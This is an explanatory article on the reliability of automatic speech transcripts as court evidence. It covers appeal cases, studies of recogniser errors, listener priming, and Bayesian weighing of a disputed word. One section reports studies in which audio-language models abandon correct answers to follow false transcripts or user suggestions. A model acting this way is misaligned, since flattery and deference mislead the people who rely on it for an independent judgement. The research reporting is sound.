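Jurors who can't make out a recording may rely instead on the transcript provided as an aid. Richard Rhodes, a forensic audio expert who contributed to Harrington's evidence, has known courts to play poor recordings over loudspeakers in echoing rooms, where it was extremely difficult to understand any of the speech. Harrington recommends giving jurors good headphones, a quiet room and the chance to replay the recording during deliberations.

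She also points out the contradiction in giving jurors a transcript because they can't follow the recording unaided, then expecting them to judge whether the transcript is accurate. If each side presents its own version, jurors are likely to favour the one they read first, which often comes from the prosecution. Harrington would prefer such disputes to be resolved before a transcript reaches the jury. She doubts that judges should do this, since priming affects them too, but she has no firm recommendation for cases with rival transcripts. Her concern is greatest for poor recordings and applies less to a case like *Smith*, where the judge found the wording clear.

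In August 2025, the committee that oversees the US federal court rules published a draft Rule 707, which deals specifically with machine-generated evidence, for public comment until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. The party would have to meet the existing standard for experts, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. On the normal timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if it survived review by the committees, the Supreme Court and Congress.

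The draft may not cover transcripts, because a person doesn't need to be an expert to say what they hear on a clear recording. It would probably have made no difference in *Smith*, where the court had the audio and didn't need the transcript as proof. But if jurors can't make out a recording for themselves, the draft might require the party offering the transcript to show that the recogniser is reliable on recordings of that kind. A developer's published WER on clear speech would be poor evidence of that.

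### Speech credited to the wrong people

Appeal courts usually work from a written record of the trial. In *Williams v. State*, decided on 23 July 2026, the Court of Appeals of Indiana reviewed the case of a man sentenced to 40 years for selling drugs. The court complained in a footnote, reproduced in Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), that the trial transcript was "far from the best". Typing errors changed the meaning of testimony, questions and objections, and some speaker labels and names of witnesses and lawyers were wrong.

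| Words in the transcript | Actual or probable speaker | Speaker named in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A motion | Prosecution | Trial court |
| An objection | Defence | Bailiff |
| A closing argument | Prosecution | Trial court |

The court wrote "presumably" when it identified the speakers of the motion and the objection, which suggests that it inferred who they were from what was said. This is fairly easy in a trial, where each person's role limits what they are likely to say. It would be much harder with a recording of two suspects planning a crime, since either of them might have said "I'll bring the gun".

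Word error rate (WER) can't detect speech attributed to the wrong speaker, because it counts only errors in the words. If a recogniser transcribed a prosecutor's 3,000-word closing argument perfectly but the software labelled it as the judge's, the WER would be zero.

The Indiana court concluded that it could review the case despite the errors. Lawyers are supposed to catch such errors earlier by checking the transcript, but the criminal law blog Simple Justice questions this safeguard. Trial lawyers often don't remember exactly what someone said, and a new lawyer who takes over for the appeal can't tell which parts of the transcript are accurate.

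In the footnote, the court also says that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, judging by the types of errors, and that people who use such systems must proofread the result. Some of the coverage implied more certainty than this. The 404 Media headline *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* omits the court's "may". Human transcribers also mishear words, misspell names and confuse speakers, so errors of these types make it more likely that software was involved but don't prove it.

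A linguist objected to the word "generative". According to Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc.* (2026), the transcript errors almost certainly came from a speech recogniser whose draft the court reporter failed to correct. The post says the language models in speech recognisers and the methods for labelling speakers (diarization) resemble the models behind chatbots but aren't really used to generate text.

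The objection is strongest for the speaker labels. Labelling software typically divides a recording into short stretches, computes a numerical summary of the voice in each one and groups the stretches that sound alike. A person or another program then names each group. None of these steps composes text. Misnaming a group could attribute an entire closing argument to the wrong speaker, and a brief objection may contain too little speech for the software to group it reliably.

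The distinction is less clear for the words themselves. A reader replied under the post that popular speech recognisers share their basic design with LLMs, that some contain an LLM, and that the court reporter might also have used an assistant to revise the draft. The reader is right about the technology, and the sentences Whisper outputs for silent audio can fairly be called generated text.

The term people use for the problem affects how they try to fix it. Someone who thinks of it as chatbot text might proofread the transcript for anything odd. That would catch a line in which a bailiff objects, but it would miss "But I need to have an attorney here", which an editor can correct only by listening to the recording.

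Reports also disagree about who wrote the footnote. Language Log attributes it to Judge Jeffrey L. Marchal and 404 Media to Judge Paul Felix. Felix is more likely, because he sits on the Court of Appeals. The first page of another of his opinions from that month, *Christain Z. Wall v. State of Indiana* (2026), names the trial judge separately from the author, so a reader could easily have taken the trial judge's name from a similar page in *Williams*.

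### A false certificate in Nova Scotia

Appeal judges can't listen to every trial again, so they often depend on certification, in which a named transcriber takes responsibility for the text. In August 2026, a father in Nova Scotia lost an appeal because he had filed AI-generated transcripts with a false certification.

*Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) describes *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, in which a self-represented father appealed an order on parenting time and child support. Under the rules of the Nova Scotia Courts, an appellant must order copies of the trial transcript and file a certificate of readiness. The father certified that he had ordered the transcript from a professional company, but the version he filed was incomplete. The court gave him a second chance.

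Lynn Connors, a lawyer for the father's former partner, compared his second version of the transcript with one she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. At least one of the two texts must be wrong at each of these points, but the comparison doesn't show which. Connors then contacted the transcriber named on both of the father's versions, who said she had neither prepared nor certified them.

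The father then admitted that he had used several AI tools to prepare his materials and had given them access to the case files on his computer. In an affidavit, he said that the AI had "hallucinated the formatting" and had taken the certification from a genuine transcript without his knowledge. He argued that dismissing the appeal would be extreme, since he could easily obtain properly certified transcripts.

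Justice Robin Gogan disagreed, writing in her ruling of 12 August that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". She found that the father knew he had not complied with the rules and carried on, and she described his conduct as "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". She gave this misconduct substantially more weight than any other factor. She added that the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record if the lawyers on the other side had not been diligent. LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers, quotes the central paragraphs of the judgment.

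The appeal therefore failed mainly because of the deception, so the ruling is weak support for the general claim that courts reject automatic transcripts. Gogan contrasted the father's conduct with obvious defects, such as a missed deadline, which a court can often let an appellant fix. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Proceedings* (2025), a notice from the same court, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal, describes AI as a potentially helpful tool when people oversee it and check its quality. If the father had labelled his transcripts as automatic drafts, they would still have broken the rules, but the court could have told him to replace them.

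### When the recording itself is unclear

The judge in *Smith* could settle the question by listening because the disputed word was audible. But secret recordings are often so indistinct that nobody can follow them without a transcript, and lawyers regularly ask whether speech recognisers could provide one. Two studies by Debbie Loakes, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, suggest the recognisers can't do so reliably.

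Recordings from real cases are unsuitable for such a test because nobody knows for certain what the speakers said. Loakes instead used 44 seconds of a band rehearsal that one of the musicians had streamed from a phone. A woman and three men talk, some of them at the same time, at varying distances from the microphone and with instruments in the background. One of the speakers verified the 116-word reference transcript.

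*Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription* (Loakes, 2022) found the automatic transcripts of this rehearsal recording effectively unusable. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) ran the same recording through eight commercial systems, some of them more than once. Two systems made no errors on a clear recording of one speaker, but the rehearsal was much harder, as four of the results show.

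| System | Words in its transcript | Of those, correct | Share of the 116 spoken words it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descript (earlier version) | 3 | 100% | 3% |
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 100% | 18% |
| Sonix | 53 | 38% | 17% |
| Whisper, June 2023 | About 80 | 73% | 50% |

The June run of Whisper was the best in the study, but it got only half of the spoken words right. The last column is a poor guide to how misleading a transcript would be. Whisper in March and Sonix got almost the same number of words right (21 and 20), and Loakes's method would give them almost the same error rate. But Whisper left the rest blank, so a lawyer could trust every word of its March transcript, although it contained nothing the men had said. Sonix added 33 wrong words, so a lawyer who relied on its transcript would be wrong more often than right. Loakes similarly says that the near-empty transcript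 from the earlier version of Descript might be safer in a forensic setting than one full of errors.

Some of Sonix's transcriptions were fluent but entirely wrong. One musician asked whether another would give a hand signal, and Sonix transcribed this as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" In a criminal investigation, that line could attract a lot of attention. Sonix had warned that the audio might produce low accuracy, but a warning on a website isn't included when someone copies the text.

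Whisper's output also changed from run to run. A musician asked, "What about another big drum fill", repeating the first two words. In June, Whisper transcribed this as a question about being comfortable. In August, it transcribed the phrase correctly from an uncompressed WAV file, but from an MP3 of the same recording it wrote, "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" Someone who ran the recording through Whisper several times could choose whichever version suited their side, and each would be genuine Whisper output.

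Other unclear recordings produce similar errors. Harrington's evidence describes a test on a phone recording of people talking in a noisy pub. One commercial system transcribed "onion bhaji" as "Nicki Minaj", and another transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage". Only the second error would be dangerous in a drugs case, because it makes sense in that context.

Loakes's first study tested forced alignment, which matches each word of an existing transcript to a point in the audio. The software places every word somewhere, even if nobody said it, and in Loakes's test it matched words to drumming and laughter. Precise timestamps can therefore make a false transcript look as if someone has checked it against the audio.

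These results come from a single short recording and from software that is more than three years old, so current systems may do considerably better. Loakes recommends careful human transcription for such material, but when her colleagues gave part of the same recording to 40 transcribers, even the best 11 got only 50% to 62% of it right. Whisper's best run was at the bottom of that range, although the comparison is rough because the people heard only one section. Some of the speech may be unintelligible to any listener, in which case the correct transcript has a gap. Harrington explains that experts mark such passages as unintelligible and write a report on the recording's limitations.

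### Police use in England and Wales

There appear to be no official or scholarly figures on how fast the use of automatic transcripts as evidence is growing. The closest evidence for England and Wales comes from a freedom of information request that Harrington and her colleagues sent to all 43 territorial police forces. Several forces replied that they were exploring speech recognisers for material such as body-worn camera footage and emergency calls. Some systems that police use to store and share evidence can also produce an automatic transcript with one click.

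Harrington worries more about the convenience of automatic transcription than about any particular recogniser. If an officer generates a transcript early in an investigation, its errors may influence what the officer then hears in the recording, even if the transcript never reaches a court. Body-worn cameras are an especially poor source, because the important speech often comes from someone far from the microphone.

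Harrington sees more potential in police interviews, which usually have better sound, but natural conversation still causes errors. People break off in the middle of words, and a recogniser may complete the fragment. In one example, a speaker said, "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the recogniser put the word "cookie" in the transcript. When an officer and a suspect talk at once, some systems leave out words that a human listener can hear easily.

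She accepts the use of a recogniser only if it produces a first draft within a controlled process and never works unsupervised. But her group's experiments on people correcting transcripts show that checking a draft is harder than it sounds. A force that adopted automatic drafts and relied on a quick read-through would gain speed but get little of the protection that supervision is supposed to provide.

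### The case for automatic transcripts

An expert transcript is seldom a realistic alternative to an automatic one. Rhodes estimates that an expert needs 60 to 100 hours to transcribe one hour of indistinct audio. That is roughly two weeks of full-time work, not counting preparation and the written report. The full process usually takes weeks or months, and because lawyers often ask for an expert late, it can delay a trial. Harrington thinks it very likely that most cases with recorded speech never involve an expert.

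Cost is also a barrier for people who represent themselves. In January 2021, a man appealing after his divorce trial told the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal that he couldn't afford to have the trial recordings transcribed and asked to transcribe them himself, which the other side opposed. An automatic draft could help someone in his position find the passages that matter and pay for a certified transcript of only those, if the court allowed a partial record.

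Without an expert, a police employee often writes the transcript, and there is no national guidance on how to transcribe these recordings. Rhodes says the quality varies greatly. In one case, officers thought two people were discussing quantities of drugs. An independent expert transcript showed that the conversation was about how much weight they could lift in the gym. Rhodes has also seen police transcripts of passages that were too unclear to transcribe or contained no speech.

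A recogniser is less exposed to this kind of error because it has no information about what the police suspect. Loakes rightly rejects the broader belief that automatic transcription is objective, since a recogniser's training data biases it towards some words. But that bias has nothing to do with the suspect in the case. The recogniser would favour drugs over dumbbells only if the sound and the surrounding words made drugs more likely. This advantage disappears if someone gives the recogniser a list of expected terms, as some recent products allow. An investigator who entered the street names of drugs would bias the software towards hearing what the police suspect.

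Fast automatic transcripts are useful when nobody has to rely on the exact words. A Canadian Lawyer survey of how Canada's courts use AI describes a pilot project at the Supreme Court of British Columbia in which software produces rough transcripts of trials. Lawyers use these uncertified transcripts instead of ordering daily ones.

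## Checking a transcript against the recording

When the exact words matter, the user can replay the recording, but priming makes people tend to hear the wording they have just read. In the museum case, it takes ten seconds to find the sentence and listen for "species" or "spices", though the user has already read "spices" in the transcript.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

Listeners combine the sounds they hear with what they already know about the situation, as Harrington explains in her evidence to the House of Lords committee. The harder the sounds are to make out, the more listeners rely on what they know. A transcript adds to that knowledge, so it affects a listener much as the language prior affects a recogniser.

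Suppose a listener starts with no expectation either way, and reading "spices" makes it seem five times as likely as "species" (the figures here are invented). If the sound favours "species" by three to one, the listener will lean towards "spices" by five to three. If the sound favours "species" by a hundred to one, the listener will favour "species" by twenty to one. Priming should therefore matter least in clear recordings, which fits *U.S. v. Smith*, where the judge heard "Do" although the transcript had "But".

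A transcript can strongly influence what people hear in a poor recording. *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there* (2018) used audio from a murder trial in which one phrase in the police transcript had been crucial to the guilty verdict. Earlier research, done too late to affect the verdict, had found that the police version of the phrase was wrong but that people who read it tended to hear it. The 2018 experiment gave listeners a made-up phrase that only vaguely fitted the sound, and a very high proportion of them heard that too.

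A suggestion can also have a lasting effect on what people hear. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks reported in 2011 that listeners who had been primed to hear a disputed phrase in an emergency call a certain way kept hearing it that way. Harrington cites their study among those showing that the order in which people see rival transcripts affects what they hear. In the museum case, the user read "species" in the assistant's summary before reading "spices" in the app, so they can't listen as though they had read neither.

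People can't easily tell that this has happened to them. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) describes an experiment in which listeners' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had heard correctly. A user who replays the sentence and reports that it is "definitely spices" may be sincere and still be repeating the transcript.

Replaying a passage many times and cleaning up the sound are both common, but neither solves the problem. Australian law treats police investigators as "ad hoc experts" on indistinct recordings because they have listened to them many times. Investigators often can make out more than other people, but Fraser argues that this is because they know the case, and that their knowledge helps them when it is right and misleads them when it is wrong. *'Enhancing' forensic audio* reports that enhancement can make a recording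 sound clearer without making the words any easier to identify reliably, and that it can make a misleading suggestion seem more plausible.

Courts' safeguards rely on checks of this kind. In Australia, the defence compares the transcript with the audio, the judge listens if the two sides disagree, and the jury is told to rely on what it hears rather than on the transcript. McMahon and Fraser (2023), in *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings*, object that everyone listens with the transcript in hand, so the checks may entrench an error instead of catching it. They think warnings to the jury are ineffective for the same reason.

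They also describe a pre-trial ruling in a murder case where detectives had amended transcripts prepared by an outside agency. The judge gave these transcripts little weight. A user who corrects an app's transcript from memory and then presents it as the app's output creates the same problem, because the text no longer comes from a source independent of the argument.

### How well people correct automatic transcripts

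Harrington's group at the University of York tested the kind of checking that most users would do. Participants had to find and correct the errors in an automatic transcript. Where the speaker said "But yeah, no", the recogniser wrote "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected this error.

That figure needs some caution because the experiment doesn't appear to have been published in full, and Harrington gives neither the number of participants nor the correction rate for other errors. Reading "Yeah I know" may have primed some of the other 60% to hear it, but others may have skimmed past the line or found the sound ambiguous. To separate these causes, researchers would need a second group who transcribed the same passage without a draft. Still, the result fits the experiment by Kuhn and colleagues described earlier, in which people correcting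 Whisper transcripts removed only about half of the errors.

People who transcribe from scratch make different mistakes. For *Transcription in noise* (Harrington, 2026), 135 people from across the UK each transcribed 24 short extracts from mock police interviews, with noise added at three levels. The table's last two columns are estimates based on the share of each type of error.

| Speech relative to noise | Words right | Words left out | Words replaced by others |
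|---|---|---|---|
| +6 dB | 84.4% | about 10% | about 6% |
| 0 dB | 69.2% | about 21% | about 10% |
| −3 dB | 49.4% | about 39% | about 12% |

As the noise grew, people mostly left gaps. These show a reader which parts of the recording are too unclear to rely on. Someone checking a finished transcript starts with no gaps and has to decide to create one. But unprimed listeners aren't reliable in heavy noise either. When one speaker said he had never got to know any of the people who worked somewhere, a participant wrote "It's hard when you spend all day working".

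### How forensic experts guard against priming

When two sides dispute a recording, a court can ask an expert to write an independent transcript and then comment on the rival versions. According to Harrington, the expert typically starts with no information about the case and writes several drafts before receiving any background that seems relevant, such as names or local slang. Context can help a listener recover words that were actually spoken, so experts delay it rather than refuse it. The early drafts also show which words the expert could make out without help.

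Wherever possible, two or more people work on each recording. In some laboratories, one person writes the transcript and another checks it, while in others each person writes a version and they compare the results. The research on priming supports writing separate versions, because a checker who reads the first draft is in much the same position as the participants in York. Harrington says that whoever checks a transcript shouldn't know about the case or any suggested wording.

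This drafting and checking helps explain why expert transcripts take so long, and some passages are still marked unintelligible. The accuracy of the rest is less clear, because recordings from real cases usually have no known correct version to score it against. Experts in the UK don't have to prove that their methods work, and there are no formal qualifications for the job. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, found that methods varied and called for research to validate them and test transcribers' proficiency. There are few measurements of how much withholding information improves expert transcripts, so the case for it rests mainly on the priming experiments.

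### A procedure for one disputed sentence

Few users could justify the cost of an expert, but the main precautions are easy to copy for a single sentence.

1. Cut a short clip from the original file, starting a sentence or two before the disputed words. Don't apply a noise filter.
2. Find someone who doesn't know about the argument and hasn't seen either wording. Give them headphones and a quiet room.
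3. Ask them to write down what they hear, leaving a gap wherever they are unsure. They can replay the clip as often as they like.
4. Repeat this with a second person before the two have talked.
5. Tell them what the recording is about, let them listen again, and note any changes separately from their first versions.
6. Show them both wordings, in a different order for each person, and ask which one fits the sound, if either does.

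If both people write "spices" at step 3, that is much better evidence than the user's own replay. If "spices" appears only at step 6, it is weak evidence, because people readily accepted the invented phrase in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*. If both leave a gap throughout, the recording may not settle the question.

This procedure removes the influence of the transcript, but the rest of the sentence still influences a fresh listener, who knows that traders are more likely to bring home spices than species. The user can also play the disputed word on its own, although single words are harder to recognise. It may help to find another place where the speaker clearly says one of the two words and compare the sounds.

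### Giving an assistant the recording and the transcript

A user in the middle of an argument over a transcript may turn to an assistant that accepts audio as an extra listener. The user will often upload the recording and paste in the disputed line together, so the assistant may not judge the audio independently. Researchers have tested how audio-language models, which take in sound and text and answer in text, respond when given both.

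*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an early test, paired 3,000 recordings with true, false or irrelevant descriptions and warned seven models that the descriptions might be inaccurate. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat was right 87.8% of the time from the audio alone but 1.7% when it also received a false description. The accuracy of the most resistant model, Audio-Flamingo2, fell from 68.0% to 35.3%. Confidence was about as high with false descriptions as with true ones in the two models for which the researchers measured it.

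These questions concerned sounds, emotions and noises such as coughs, not the words someone said. The models also recognised emotions poorly, getting at most 49.9% right from the audio alone, so relying on the description was somewhat reasonable for those questions. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) is closer to the case of a disputed transcript. It used 57,602 pairs of recorded sentences and false transcripts in eight languages. Each transcript differed from the speech in one detail, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard.

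| Model | Right from audio alone | Answers that followed the false transcript | The same, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% |

Poor speech recognition can't fully explain why the models followed false transcripts. Gemini made errors in 2.8% of cases when given only the recording, but followed the false transcript in 16.6%. The problem was worse for Chinese speakers, where Gemini followed the transcript 31.8% of the time and GPT-4o 42.8%.

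Two studies looked inside open models to find out whether the false text stops the model from processing the sound. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, ran five models on English examples from Billa's collection, with and without the false line. Adding the line reduced accuracy from 96.5% to 34.4%. For cases in which the line had reversed a correct answer, they copied the model's internal state just before the answer from the run without the line into the run with it. This restored the correct answer in 88% of those cases. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that information from the audio was still present in two models, but the components processing text suppressed it.

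The comparison with human priming is only partly right. People who read a misleading transcript seem to hear different words, whereas these models retain the information needed for the right answer but give more weight to the text when they answer.

### What changes if the model answers before it gets the text

Asking a model to make its own transcript first may not stop it from following a false one already in the prompt. When Billa tried this with Gemini on English and Japanese recordings, the share of answers that followed the false text rose from 19% to 33%. Perhaps the model sometimes copied the false words into its own transcript, which then appeared to confirm them. Telling the model that the transcript was "deliberately corrupted" cut the share to 3.8%, but a user who doesn't know which wording is right can't honestly say that. The test used only false transcripts, so it doesn't show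 whether the same warning would lead a model to reject a true one.

The models followed the false text much less often when the first transcript came from a system that had no access to that text. Billa had Whisper transcribe the recordings, then gave Gemini and GPT-4o the Whisper transcript and the false text instead of the audio, with similar warnings about which one to trust. Gemini followed the false text 1.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.9% of the time.

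Those figures cover only the 93.3% of recordings in which Whisper got the key word right. Even if both models had got all the rest wrong, their error rates would have been about 8%, well below the 16.6% and 23.2% they had with the audio. But Whisper did the transcribing, so this doesn't directly test an assistant that transcribes first and reads the rival line later.

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026), a more relevant study, examines flattery and user pressure. It compares suggestions built into the question with suggestions made after the model had answered. The table shows the results on a general set of questions about speech, music and other sounds. The first two columns give the share of right answers that the model abandoned after a wrong suggestion. The last two give the share of wrong answers that it corrected after a correct suggestion.

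| Model | Right answers lost, suggestion first | Right answers lost, suggestion after | Wrong answers fixed, suggestion first | Wrong answers fixed, suggestion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1% | 8.8% | 75.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 53.9% | 16.5% | 72.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.0% | 12.1% | 72.0% | 10.9% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 47.9% | 12.9% | 66.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 65.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 19.4% |

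Four of the five models were far less likely to abandon a right answer, and far less likely to correct a wrong one, if they had answered before receiving the suggestion. An early answer is therefore a useful record of what the model produced from the sound alone, but the fact that the model later kept that answer is little evidence that it was right.

Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of suggestion also differed in wording. The effect nearly vanished for Gemini on spoken arithmetic problems, where it abandoned about 2% of its right answers either way. In a separate comparison on arithmetic and moral questions, Gemini abandoned 4.1% of its right answers on average when the user typed the challenge and 20.5% when the user spoke it.

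The order of the inputs can affect whether a model follows the text or the audio. Cho and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the audio and about 50% when the text came first. Ultravox favoured the text in either order, so putting the recording last isn't a dependable fix.

Leaving the text out works better, at least for clear speech. In three of the models that Gao and colleagues tested on spoken sentences, using the answer from the audio alone raised accuracy by 57.5 to 63.5 percentage points when the text was false and lowered it by at most one point when the text was true. On questions about other sounds, where the models were weaker, the loss when the text was true was as high as 45 points.

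A user who wants an assistant's opinion on the museum recording should start a new conversation, because the old one already contains both wordings. The user should upload only the clip, ask for a transcript, and save the answer before mentioning "species" or "spices".

Even then, the answer deserves less trust than these accuracy figures suggest. The recordings were mostly short and clear, and the false transcripts usually swapped words that sound quite different, such as "three" and "five". None of the studies tested near-homophones in a poor recording, where even a model that receives only the audio has to rely on which word is more likely in context. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, though, and current assistants may do better.

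## How to calculate the weight of a disputed output

A fresh listener, an assistant and a speech recogniser can each report the wrong word. To combine their reports, the user in the museum case has to work out how far each report should shift the odds between "species" and "spices". Forensic scientists do this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one account is true than if the other is.

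### Deriving the rule

Call the wording in the transcript B ("spices") and the rival wording A ("species"), and let R be the event that the recogniser writes B. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the probability of each wording once someone has read the transcript:

P(B | R) = P(R | B) × P(B) / P(R)

P(A | R) = P(R | A) × P(A) / P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(R), the overall chance that the recogniser writes B:

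P(B | R) / P(A | R) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(R | B) / P(R | A)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how much more probable "spices" was than "species" before anyone looked at the transcript. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the recogniser writes "spices" when the speaker says "spices", divided by the chance that it writes "spices" when the speaker says "species". A ratio of 1 means the transcript is no evidence either way.

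*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces this use of the rule in forensic science to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1977. The expert supplies the ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. In *Likelihood ratio calculation for a disputed-utterance analysis with limited available data*, Morrison, Lindh and Curran (2014) applied the rule to a Swedish murder case in which a witness in a recorded police interview had said either "dom", meaning "they", or the name "Tim". The evidence they analysed was measurements of the sound rather than a recogniser's transcript, but the question has the same form.

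### Why word error rate gives neither number

A word error rate (WER) averages over every word and every kind of error, whereas the ratio is calculated from two figures about one pair of words. The invented example of over-correction, in which 80 speakers said "spices" and 20 said "species", shows how much the two measures can differ.

| Recogniser | Overall accuracy | Writes "spices" if the speaker said it | Writes "spices" if the speaker said "species" | Likelihood ratio |
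|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sound alone | 75% | 60/80 = 0.75 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 3 |
| Uses sound and language prior | 80% | 80/80 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 1 |

The more accurate recogniser provides no evidence, because it writes "spices" whatever the speaker says. Anyone who already knew traders usually bring home spices would learn nothing from its transcript.

Real products with similar error rates also differ in the errors they make. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues played English messages read by one speaker to eleven recognisers. In a quiet room, ElevenLabs had a word error rate of 12.8% and Deepgram 13.6%, but Deepgram replaced 5.8% of the words with wrong ones and ElevenLabs only 2.8%. Most of ElevenLabs's errors were extra words. Zoom and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate in the quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On 16 whispered messages,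 Zoom's rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's 8.8%, mainly because Zoom left out more than a quarter of the words.

The CARB dataset comes closer to what the ratio requires. Al-Ali and colleagues counted how often each recogniser replaced an unexpected answer with the expected one. This gives an average of P(R | A) over many pairs of words, but not the figure for "species" and "spices". The recognisers made this replacement more often when they also received the question, so the same line of text is weaker evidence when the recogniser had more context to guess from.

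### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the talk took place at a natural history museum and was otherwise about animals, so the odds that the speaker said "spices" are 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) before anyone opens the transcription app. In a sentence like this one, recorded from the back of a hall, the app writes "spices" 70% of the time when the speaker says "spices" and 20% of the time when the speaker says "species".

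Likelihood ratio = 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5

Posterior odds = 1/4 × 3.5 = 0.875

Probability of "spices" = 0.875 / (1 + 0.875) = 47%

The transcript more than doubles the probability of "spices", but "species" remains slightly more likely. It would be the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that "spices" is 80% likely because the app makes this mistake only 20% of the time. The fallacy confuses the chance of the evidence if a claim is false with the chance that the claim is false given the evidence.

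Now the user runs the file through a second app, which also writes "spices". The same rule applies again, but the second ratio has to take the first reading as given:

Second ratio = P(R₂ | R₁, B) / P(R₂ | R₁, A)

If the second recogniser is independent of the first and has the same figures, its ratio is also 3.5. The odds become 0.875 × 3.5 = 3.06, and the probability of "spices" rises to 75%.

But many apps run the same underlying model. Suppose the second app uses the same model as the first and repeats its reading in 95% of cases if the speaker said "spices" and 85% if the speaker said "species". The ratio is 0.95 / 0.85 = 1.12, which raises the probability only from 47% to 49%. Disagreement would be more informative. The second app would give a different reading in 5% of cases if the speaker said "spices" and 15% if the speaker said "species", so the ratio would be one third and the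 probability would fall to 23%.

Most pairs of recognisers probably lie somewhere between independence and duplication. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models are wrong together. With p₁ and p₂ for their error rates and ρ for the correlation between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

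If two apps each write "spices" 20% of the time when the speaker said "species", the chance that both do so is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The same algebra gives 0.49 + 0.21ρ when the speaker did say "spices". The table is based on the assumption that ρ is the same in both cases, and the prior odds stay at 1 to 4.

| Correlation ρ | Both write "spices" if the speaker said it | Both write "spices" if the speaker said "species" | Combined ratio | Probability of "spices" |
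|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 4.0% | 12.3 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 55.3% | 8.8% | 6.3 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 61.6% | 13.6% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 65.8% | 16.8% | 3.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 3.5 | 47% |

A correlation of 0.3 already removes half of what an independent second transcript would have added. For the app built on the same model, the correlation is about 0.8.

### How far speech recognisers share their errors

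Two speech recognisers from different companies may both have been trained on transcripts from the same third recogniser. Developers often train a new recogniser on an existing one's transcripts because human transcripts cost far more. According to Zolkepli, the developers of Distil-Whisper and of the Japanese model Kotoba-Whisper used Whisper's transcripts in this way. Nvidia also used them for Granary, a speech collection in 25 languages, and then trained Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 on Granary.

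These developers filtered out the worst transcripts first. Zolkepli argues that filtering cleans the training data without correcting the behaviour, since the new model gets almost no examples of audio whose correct transcript is blank. Zolkepli didn't measure how many errors the newer models share with Whisper. Nvidia also added non-speech audio when it trained Canary-1B-v2, which may have reduced the errors the model inherited. The stock phrases that OpenAI's and Nvidia's recognisers both invented on earnings calls are consistent with Zolkepli's account, but they could also have arisen because both companies trained on similar video captions.

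Recognisers can also fail together because the recording is hard. Mansoor and colleagues found that all eleven recognisers had a WER above 30% on 21 of 220 non-English clips, 20 of them in Emirati or Saudi Arabic. Of all 326 speech clips, English included, only 23 were that hard for exactly one recogniser. Some of the shared difficulty may come from the reference transcripts, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

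Human listeners aren't wholly independent of speech recognisers either. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) compared human and machine error rates speaker by speaker in two sets of conversations. The correlation was 0.65 in one set and 0.73 in the other, so people and software tended to make more errors with the same speakers, though they didn't necessarily get the same words wrong.

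There is good evidence that agreement can be informative even when the models are related. Lathouwers and colleagues compared Whisper with a smaller Whisper model that had received further training on children's speech. Among Dutch dialogue sentences in which an LLM detected no oddities, 11.1% of the smaller model's transcripts contained an error. The error rate was 2.6% among the subset that both models transcribed identically, so agreement raised the odds that a transcript was correct nearly fivefold. The English error rates were 16.6% and 2.0%, which give a factor of about ten. Both factors are rough because so few errors remained.

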